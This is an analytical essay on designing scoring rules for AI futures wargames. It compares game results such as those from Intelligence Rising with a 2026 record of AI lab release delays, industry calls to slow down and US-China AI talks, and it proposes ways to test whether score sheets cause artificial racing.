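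Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original start date or will see the training begin. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts that there was some delay, because the share prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes a much longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months.

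In the Armstrong model, even a leader with an enmity of 1 spends part of its lead on safety, so doing this doesn't prove that a company is indifferent to winning. Continuing to wait after a rival had caught up would be a better sign of low enmity, but none of these pauses was clearly a case of that.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed slower development. At the end of the month, several companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves.

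By 30 November there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. That day, Amodei published a second essay suggesting that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work. OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set, including the end of 2026 for hiring an outside auditor and the end of January 2027 for minimum internal standards.

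The statements fit two explanations, since companies might ask for rules that bind everyone because they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma or because they want to keep smaller competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, takes the second view. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. The delays are somewhat better evidence of concern about safety, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not need to slow itself down.

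Governments have taken smaller steps. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their official texts are almost the same, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). When the leaders met again in November, the two sides had yet to settle the details of the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These steps show that rivals can cooperate on AI, but not that they will slow down, because neither country had to train a smaller model or build fewer data centres.

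### Setting the games beside this record

In the 43 analysed games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Real companies have delayed releases, so the finding is not a general rule about AI companies. For example, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra when it was close to release and a direct competitor was about to go public.

The games couldn't have produced most of the delays seen in 2026. A turn in the online version represents two years, so Anthropic's minimum delay of six weeks would be about 6% of a turn, and OpenAI's 11 days about 1.5%. A player might have taken six extra weeks for testing if the rules had offered them. The AI 2027 exercise, where half an hour of play can cover one to three months, comes much closer to the timescale of real companies' decisions.

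The systems also differed. GPT-6.1 Astra was one release in a series, and OpenAI had a successor on sale within two months, whereas transformative AI in Intelligence Rising can decide the whole game. Waiting is much riskier there because a team may never get another chance, but an unsafe system is also much more dangerous, which gives the team a better reason to wait. The 2026 record doesn't show which consideration would matter more to a company that believed its next model would determine the future. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, and also that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. These two commitments could conflict.

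The game record is also more complete than the public one, because facilitators offered nearly every team the chance to wait and noticed when it refused. In real life, a pause gets into the news, but executives' decision to go ahead after considering a delay usually doesn't. The public record therefore contains some examples of restraint but no rate to compare with zero out of 43. It is also weak evidence of overall speed. A few weeks before the November delay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

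Some of what players did looks fairly accurate in hindsight. In games played before August 2024, company teams kept telling governments how important safety was while putting most of their effort into getting ahead. Two years later, companies were asking Congress for mandatory audits and releasing new models in the same month. Players also tended to portray China as taking safety at least as seriously as the United States. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules. This matches the games only in what leaders say in public, which is easier than acting on it.

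### What a national score leaves out

If a designer scored each government only on "national advantage", the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would earn no points, because it puts neither country ahead. Both leaders presumably want it because an automated mistake could start a war that neither country survives. Grieco's states would also value the agreement, since they care about relative power mainly as a way to survive. A score that counts only power leaves out that goal.

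Elections give an American president reasons to make deals that would lose points under a national-advantage score. Trump's party lost seats in the November midterms, and he told Xi he would ask him to "do more for our farmers". An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said a farm deal could help Trump at home after the losses in agricultural states. A president might well ease chip restrictions in exchange for soybean purchases, but a player who did so under that score would seem to be making a mistake.

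Companies care about profit, which can be a reason to hurry, as people who write about AI races often assume. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But on the day Anthropic announced a six-week training delay, its shares rose 15.9%. Tech Trenches cautions that funds tracking a global index had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the delay. Investors at least didn't treat the delay as a disaster. A game in which every lost month reduces a company's budget can't represent that reaction.

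The law can discourage recklessness, but it can also discourage agreements that would prevent it. A week after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law and reduces what customers get for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least make them possible. In most AI futures games, two chief executives can agree to slow down without facing a lawsuit, so cooperating this way is easier for players than for the people they represent.

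Reputation matters partly because labs compete for staff. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The post notes that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Still, if Amodei is even partly right, a company can gain researchers by being careful. In Intelligence Rising, where talent determines how fast a team advances, careful companies could then be among the fastest.

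Giving an organisation a single score also treats its members as if they shared the same goals. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that report. The US government was divided too. Bessent complained about delays at the Commerce Department in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips. Trump, who had reportedly put off tougher limits, told reporters that you wouldn't want to insult China just before arriving there. In the early Intelligence Rising games, two players shared each organisation, so they could have similar disagreements. A player who runs an organisation alone and has one score to raise will probably act more consistently than any real government.

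## How designers reward realistic goals and keep a game playable

A player with ten minutes to choose two actions can't weigh all these conflicting motives, even if a designer writes them into the role brief. If the president's brief lists a lead over China, safe AI, a farm deal, low unemployment and a majority in Congress as goals, the player will probably have forgotten much of the list by the second turn.

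A simple win rule gives players direction. According to *Victory Conditions*, a chapter of an online book on wargame design, the win rule shapes every decision players make, so designers should settle it early and build the rest of the game to support it.

Slitherine's *ICBM* (2025), a developer diary for a computer game about nuclear war, describes how a badly chosen rule can spoil a game even when the players are computer-controlled and have no pride or grudges. In the game's longest mode, the computer-controlled countries mainly tried to win on points, so they attacked almost anyone once they were ready. High pollution ends the game, so past a certain level they attacked even when they weren't ready, to score a few more points before it ended. Retaliation raised pollution further, other countries joined in, and matches meant to be long contests for territory ended early in all-out war.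 The score wasn't the only cause, because Slitherine had also tuned these players more for nuclear war than for holding territory. Its planned changes include making territory the default way to win, cutting the default pollution level to a fifth and setting conditions for using nuclear weapons. Because Slitherine plans to make these changes together, the new version can't be used to measure how much the score mattered.

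Human players can also win in ways that the designer thought too foolish to forbid. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how professional military games fail, gives the example of winning by starting a global war. The players know they have to defeat one country, but nobody has told them to avoid provoking another, because the designers thought that was common sense. Players with junior jobs are especially likely to miss this, since they tend to concentrate on tactics.

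A faithful but confusing brief causes a different problem. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players make trouble or drop out of their roles, and tend to get others to do the same. Players who feel they have no control, perhaps because they lose without knowing why, behave in much the same way.

### Several aims for one role

The board game designer V.P.J. Arponen thought world politics no longer had a single way to win after the Cold War. InsideGMT's *Order & Opportunity* explains how Arponen built this into a game about the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. Players collect political, economic and military "agenda points" and convert them into victory points. They get a poor return for converting them during the game, but at the end each player can convert all their points of one type one for one. A player with six political points, two economic and one military therefore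 gets six victory points, while a player with three of each gets only three.

Players have a reason to pick a priority and stick to it, which Arponen compares to building a legacy. An AI futures game could similarly let the player acting as president choose whether security, prosperity or safety will count most. That would make the brief easier to follow, but the choice might reflect the player's own background more than a president's likely priorities, as when an economist picks prosperity out of habit.

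*Order & Opportunity* also has only one winner. Agenda points come from small, fixed pools, and a player who earns a point can either keep it or take one away from a rival. Players can therefore set each other back even though they have different ways to win. Arponen wrote about the design while the game was still in development and reports no playtests of this rule.

The designer can instead fix the weights, for example at 50% for security, 30% for the economy and 20% for re-election. Players can then compare two moves quickly, but they may not follow the priorities on the sheet. Suppose an economic action raises the economy score by ten points out of 100, while a military action raises the security score by five. The economic action adds 3 points to the total and the military action adds 2.5, so a president whose brief puts security first scores more by working on the economy. The designer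 therefore has to consider how much an action can raise each score, as well as the score's weight.

### Private and different aims

Giving teams different aims makes a shared leaderboard less meaningful, since it is hard to say whether a re-elected president did better than a solvent AI company. In *13 Days*, a two-player board game about the Cuban missile crisis, each player selects a hidden agenda in each of three rounds, which determines the battleground or arena that will earn prestige for whoever dominates it. A player who pushes too far can trigger nuclear war and lose the game. Players therefore have a clear immediate goal and a reason to pursue it with restraint.

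A team playing China might try to get export controls relaxed in one turn and to find work for young graduates in the next. Short-term agendas like these should keep the team busy and stop one aim from dominating the session. But if the agendas change too often, the government will look erratic, and no other team will trust it to keep a ten-year treaty.

Private aims can also create conflict within one side. In *AFTERSHOCK*, a game about a humanitarian crisis, up to four players or teams must work together. The Australian Army's *The Army Battle Lab Professional Gaming List 2025* (2025) recommends it for showing how organisations' objectives can conflict with the outcome of the mission. An AI futures game could split the American government between a commerce secretary who wants chip sales and a security adviser who opposes them. This would restore some of the division that is lost when one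 player with a single score represents the whole government.

A commenter on *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* recommends the win condition of *New Angeles*, in which companies compete to profit from a city without ruining it. At the start, each player draws a card naming another player, and only has to outscore that player to win. In an AI game with five teams, each could cooperate freely with three of the others, and several could win. But a Chinese government that cares only about outscoring the European Union is no more realistic than one that wants to beat everybody. If the designer assigns the rivals instead, so that China has to outscore the United States, the rule builds in the rivalry that the game was supposed to examine.

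Hidden aims also create suspicion that may have no real-world counterpart. Another commenter describes *Dead of Winter*, a game about survivors, one of whom may secretly be a traitor. Every player has a personal goal that works slightly against the group, such as hoarding food, so everyone behaves a little like a traitor. A designer who wants teams to have different aims without this suspicion can make the aims public and let teams hide only their plans.

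### Targets that don't depend on rivals

A team with an absolute target can succeed without another team failing. The online essay *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* proposes the name "cohabitive" for games that work this way.

Many historical wargames base such targets on what really happened. In an example from Weuve and colleagues, the German player wins if Berlin holds out until October 1945, about five months longer than it did, even if Germany's cities are in ruins. This gives even someone playing a doomed country something to aim for. AI futures games have no historical result to use, so the designer has to guess what would count as doing well. Players will have nothing left to do by the third turn if the target is too easy, and they will gamble to reach it if it is too hard, as teams do when they are just short of a winning threshold.

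A designer could borrow a method from duplicate bridge, in which different tables play the same cards and players compare their results with others who held the same hand. Two groups would play the same AI scenario in separate rooms, and the team playing China in one room would compare its result with that of the team playing China in the other. Each team would still have a rival to beat, but couldn't gain by sabotaging it. This needs twice as many people, and a lucky dice roll could still decide which team did better.

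Absolute targets don't remove every threat. In *Nemesis*, players try to survive on a spaceship full of aliens while completing individual objectives, and more than one can win. The commenter who recommended *New Angeles* says that this removes the temptation to wreck the game for others after losing hope of winning, but later admits that players quite often refuse to let anyone leave until they have what they need, and threaten that everyone will die otherwise. Sabotage is rarely a real concern, mainly because players usually realise they are going to fail too late to damage the ship. But in an AI futures game, a desperate country might still have several turns in which to release a stolen model.

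Jeremy, in *Proposed Scoring system for Group Campaign*, suggests another absolute score, for a computer game about the Pacific war. Each player would be scored on the bases that matter to their own service, so a Japanese army player could "lose the war, but win the game". Jeremy hopes this would stop people from quitting when their side seems to be losing, but reports no test of it. The drawback is that an army player could score well by guarding the army's bases while the country collapses. Similarly, an AI company with a market share target could reach it during a catastrophe unless the rules prevented this.

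### Grading the fate of the world

Designers usually answer that problem with a collective loss condition, but a shared interest may not be enough to make players cooperate. In *Semi-cooperative Games*, an essay for the League of Gamemakers, a designer concludes from running a dungeon adventure with real money as treasure that "We can all win, AND I can win the most" always turns into "I can win". The 12 players couldn't reach the biggest prizes without helping each other, yet hardly anyone did. Players who could have put a horde of skeletons to sleep kept the spell to themselves. About six characters survived, with little treasure, though everyone seems to have had a good time.

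"Always" is too strong, given the *Castle Panic* groups who didn't bother to count their points. Real money made people more cooperative in Gallo's laboratory experiment, so money can't be the whole explanation here. But the dungeon game is a useful warning to designers who expect a shared danger to be enough to make players cooperate.

The same designer suggests letting players escape with what they have already collected, so that nobody can drag them down. Players can't escape an AI catastrophe, but a treaty could serve a similar purpose. A trailing country might lock in 40 points out of 100 by accepting inspections and giving up its most advanced project. It would lose those points only in a catastrophe, so it would have something to protect. The designer also suggests removing the ending in which everybody dies. In *Eat the Earth*, one of the designer's own projects, the game ended when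 the planet could no longer support life, and the richest player won. The essay calls this "depressingly real", but players can't learn to avoid the ending from a score like that.

Designers can also grade the state of the world on a scale instead of dividing outcomes into survival and catastrophe. A facilitator might give 0 points for catastrophe, 25 for a disaster that people contained after heavy losses, 50 for safe AI under one country's control and 100 for safe AI with widely shared benefits. A team that can no longer reach the best result would still have a reason to prevent catastrophe.

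If the facilitator multiplies the world's grade by a team's own score, a team with no points of its own gets zero in every world and has nothing to lose. Adding the two avoids this but lets a high team score make up for a ruined world. A team with 90 points of its own in a ruined world worth zero gets 90, while a team with 20 in a world worth 60 gets 80. A better rule is to add the two scores unless there is a catastrophe, in which case everyone gets zero.

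Someone has to rank the possible outcomes of the game. An American president might give safe AI under American control a score of 100, while the Chinese government might give it 10. Each role should therefore have its own scoring table, agreed on with people who know the actor. Even with a good table, a team may leave the work of improving the world to others.

Blaming one player for a catastrophe can reward other players for causing it. In *Twilight Struggle* (2007), the second-edition rulebook for the Cold War game, nuclear tension runs from 5 (peace) down to 1 (nuclear war), and the player whose turn it is loses if war starts. If the American player hosts the Olympic Games when tension is at level 2, the Soviet player can win by boycotting them, because the boycott starts a nuclear war during the American turn. An AI game that punished only the team whose system failed would have a similar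 loophole, because rivals could gain from sabotaging that team's safety work.

The possibility of a single winner can also undermine a shared goal. A commenter on the board games post recalls a cooperative mode of *Rune Age* with a card that could appear late in the game and let one player win alone. The threat of that card would make players compete earlier, so as far as the commenter remembers, the group removed it. An AI that gives its owner permanent dominance has the same effect in an AI futures game, but a designer can't remove it without changing what the game is about.

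### A prize for second place

In the space race in *Twilight Struggle*, the first country to reach lunar orbit gets three points and the second gets one. If an AI game awarded points for first and second place in that proportion, and gave none for a catastrophe, enmity would be two-thirds. With the odds used earlier, the trailing player would do better to hold back than to attack the leader, by 0.29 to 0.20. But a player choosing between racing and care would still do better to race, by 0.52 to 0.43. Care would become the better choice only if second place were worth at least about 55% of first.

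So even a modest second prize can prevent desperate attacks, but preventing the race takes a large one. The prize's wording also matters because, if several teams can deploy AI, rewarding the second team for finishing encourages it to launch another system that might be unsafe. The designer should instead reward it for having a good position in a world that someone else has made safe, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits and no foreign troops on its territory.

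Some players will ignore a prize for second place. *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* asks whether people would rather take a certain second place or try for first and risk finishing third. In a tournament where only first place counts, any chance of first is better, but in ordinary games people differ. A designer who relies on a second prize should therefore ask players beforehand which they would choose.

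### Voters, boards and generals

A game can include domestic pressure without scoring it. For example, a president whose approval falls below 40% could lose one of two actions in the next turn because Congress blocks it. The player has to keep approval above 40% but gains nothing by raising it to 90%. This might avoid a problem in Intelligence Rising, where American teams sometimes used their actions only to improve their chances of re-election.

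The rules could have a company's board dismiss a chief executive who loses too much money or causes a serious accident. The same player would then continue as the successor, with a new brief. If the board dismisses executives only for losing money, it encourages players to race, while dismissing them only for accidents encourages caution.

*Twilight Struggle* shows how strong such pressure can be. Every turn, each superpower must spend a minimum number of points on military operations such as coups, and the opponent gains a victory point for each point not spent. The minimum equals the level on the tension scale, which rises as the world gets calmer. At level 5, the calmest, a player who took no military action would give an opponent who met the requirement five victory points a turn, and 20 win the game. An AI game could use a similar rule to represent hawks in a government, but an observer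 who didn't know about the rule might conclude that the player was naturally aggressive.

Another solution is to let people play the domestic actors. Brynen, in *Gaming Peace and Stabilization Operations*, complains that too many wargames treat local politics as a backdrop. He recommends playing the locals as major actors and wants games to have a political logic that goes beyond "imposed 'objectives'". A player who has to win over a hostile senator will understand that constraint better than one who reads about it in a brief. But adding the senator makes the game larger, and the player in that role may have little to do for an hour.

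### Endings that leave time for consequences

Hiding the last turn, or letting a die decide it, makes a final betrayal harder to plan, but in the laboratory it didn't stop people from racing. Players in a live session can also guess when the game will end from how long the room is booked.

After the teams take their last actions, a facilitator can instead play out two more years without them and base any score on the world at the end of that period. A government that breaks a treaty on the last turn then faces the retaliation it would otherwise have escaped. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) makes the general point that time has to pass in a wargame for players to face the consequences of their decisions. Weuve and colleagues list scenarios that stop too soon among the ways a game can fail.

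The facilitator decides what happens in an epilogue, so teams may try to please the facilitator on the last turn. Sealed instructions would help. Before the final turn, each team would write down how it would respond to a broken treaty, an attack or an offer to share AI, and the facilitator would have to follow those instructions.

### Scoring the portrayal

A game can also reward players for acting like the people they represent. After each turn, judges might give the person playing the Chinese president up to five points for how convincing their decisions were, regardless of the results. That player would then have a reason to pass up a winning move that no Chinese president would make.

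A drawback of scoring realism is that judges reward what they expect. If they think Chinese leaders are reckless, a player who makes China act recklessly earns five points, and the game reinforces the judges' opinion. Weuve and colleagues describe two mistakes in playing an opponent: assuming that the opponent thinks as you do, and rigidly following its accepted doctrine. Points for realism discourage the first mistake but can encourage the second. They also discourage the unlikely actions that make these games useful for exploring possible futures.

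Players who know they are being marked can also become timid. The Ministry of Defence warns that undue assessment, even if unintended, stifles innovation and risk-taking, and describes the ideal wargame as "safe to fail". Judges could mark players' reasons instead of their moves. A surprising decision would then earn full marks if the player explained it in terms of the actor's interests, although this would favour articulate players.

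### Keeping the score back, or leaving it out

Points that players see only at the end may matter less to them. One commenter on the board games post thinks this is part of why *Castle Panic* works. The group wins or loses together and sees the points afterwards, so the points are only bragging rights or information for next time.

Players still need to see what their actions did. The Ministry of Defence wants a simulation's outcomes and the reasons for them to be clear to everyone. A facilitator can show players the results without showing any points, for example by announcing that unemployment has reached 9% and that Japan has left the export agreement. If players don't know the scoring formula either, they will guess at it, and some may feel cheated when they learn in the debrief that something they ignored was worth half the score.

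Leaving out the score avoids this, and players can still try hard. The Ministry of Defence regards a thinking opponent as perhaps the most important feature of a wargame, and says that professional games can and, where appropriate, should be fun. It also quotes Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, who call games "story-living experiences", and cites the wargaming scholar Philip Sabin in saying that players learn by exploring, experimenting and competing within the game's artificial world. Games can offer all of this without points. In the League of Gamemakers essay, the designer says that a fully cooperative role-playing version of the board game *Wiz-War* worked extremely well, and wonders whether adding treasure to count as points would make it less fun.

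A game without a score also gives the organiser less control over what players want. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) discusses the argument that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. A score would only partly solve this. The Ministry of Defence points out that players make different choices even from the same starting position, so no wargame is strictly reproducible. But with a written score, the organiser at least knows what the players had reason to do and can change those incentives.

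### One government's score sheet

Suppose a designer scores the American government on two goals. A safe outcome is worth 80% of the score, whoever builds the AI. Finishing first is worth the other 20%, but counts only if there is no catastrophe. As in the earlier example, racing brings a 40% chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, an 80% chance of finishing first. Taking care lowers the chance of catastrophe to 20% and the chance of finishing first without one to 30%.

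| | Racing | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe outcome | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Chance of a safe outcome with America first | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Score if first place carries 20% and safety 80% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Score if first place carries 60% and safety 40% | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Under the first sheet, racing scores 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58 and care scores 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.69. If the weights change to 60% and 40% and everything about AI, China and the president stays the same, racing leads by 0.53 to 0.46.

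The weight on finishing first plays the same role as enmity in the earlier formula, so the better choice switches from care to racing at about 45%. Care is still very slightly better at 45%, but racing is better at 46%. A designer who chose between those two figures because one looked neater would be deciding which strategy is better before the game began.

A designer can impose cooperation just as easily as racing. A designer who hopes that leaders will be sensible could hand out the first sheet, see the president hold back in all ten sessions, and report that governments act responsibly once they understand the danger, when the presidents were only following the sheet. The Ministry of Defence says that designers mustn't build wargames to reinforce preconceived answers, and Weuve and colleagues point out that an outcome can be preordained without anyone intending it.

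The wording of a scoring line can matter more than its weight. If the safety line reads "our country develops AI safely", a rival's safe AI earns the president no points. Both lines then score points only when America finishes first with a safe system, so racing scores higher, by 0.48 to 0.24, whatever their weights. A designer who gives safety 80% of the score could believe that the game rewards caution and still see every team race.

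The odds behind the safety roll matter too. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, it scores higher even under the first sheet, by 0.72 to 0.69. A report on a game should therefore include both the sheet and the odds.

Nobody knows how much weight a real government puts on finishing first, but people who have worked in one may be able to give a range. If they say 10% to 30%, care is better throughout that range at the original odds, and a score sheet of 20% and 80% is a fair choice. If they say 30% to 60%, whether care is better depends on which end is right, and the designer should run the game with score sheets from both ends.

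### Testing a score sheet

Weuve and colleagues quote Perla, who defines a wargame's validity by whether its problems are real or "artificial ones generated only by the gaming environment". Artificial racing is one of these artificial problems. A designer can look for it by running the same scenario under two score sheets, asking players why they acted as they did, and having experts on the real actors judge the moves without knowing which sheet the players had.

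The two sheets should differ only in their weights, with the weight on finishing first below 45% on one and above 45% on the other, because the better choice changes at that point. The sheets that put 20% and 60% on finishing first would work. If both weights were below 45%, a player who followed the score perfectly would behave the same way under either sheet, and the test would show no difference.

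Organisers should assign groups to the sheets at random and give every group the same briefing, odds and number of turns. The facilitator shouldn't know which sheet a group has, because they may start narrating one set of games as more dangerous. Players who discuss their scores aloud could reveal their sheet, so teams could submit written moves to a facilitator in another room.

Full sessions are too slow for this test. The Ministry of Defence recommends that most wargames be cheap, frequent and small, which would suit it better. Each group could start from the same prepared crisis, with a rival two months behind and a system ready to deploy, and play two turns in under an hour. For example, 14 of 20 groups might race under one sheet and 6 of 20 under the other. If the sheet made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time.

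Players should write down their reasons as soon as they commit to a move, before they see the result. Weuve and colleagues cite an estimate by Stephen Downes-Martin of the Naval War College that 90% of the data in a game is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone records it immediately. Useful questions include what the player was trying to achieve, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether the person they represent would have done the same. The answers can show whether a player was pursuing points ("we needed the points") or reasoning in role ("Congress would never forgive us for coming second"). Players may make their motives sound better than they were, so organisers should promise not to attach names to the answers.

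An organiser then has to remove any mention of points before giving the experts each position as the player saw it and the move the player made. The experts don't see the sheet, the dice or what happened next. Each expert estimates how likely the real government or company would be to make that move in that position. They should also rate some plausible moves that nobody made, because experts who see only the players' moves may come to regard those moves as normal.

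| Effect of putting more weight on finishing first | Experts' view of the racing moves | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Players race more | Unlikely in reality | The heavier weight causes artificial racing |
| Players race more | Likely in reality | The lighter weight makes players too cooperative |
| Little change | Unlikely in reality | Something else causes artificial racing, such as the turn limit, the odds or the way the facilitator presents the game |
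| Little change | Likely in reality | Players may be racing for reasons that the real actors share |

Players' stated reasons help check these explanations. If players raced more under the second sheet but rarely mentioned points, the organiser should look for other differences between the groups before attributing the extra racing to the weights.

The experts can be wrong too. None of them has seen a president decide whether to deploy an AI that might give one country permanent dominance, and former officials may remember their own governments as more careful than those governments were. Several experts should judge each move separately. If they disagree widely about a move, the designer has no good reason to choose a score sheet that makes that move the obvious choice.
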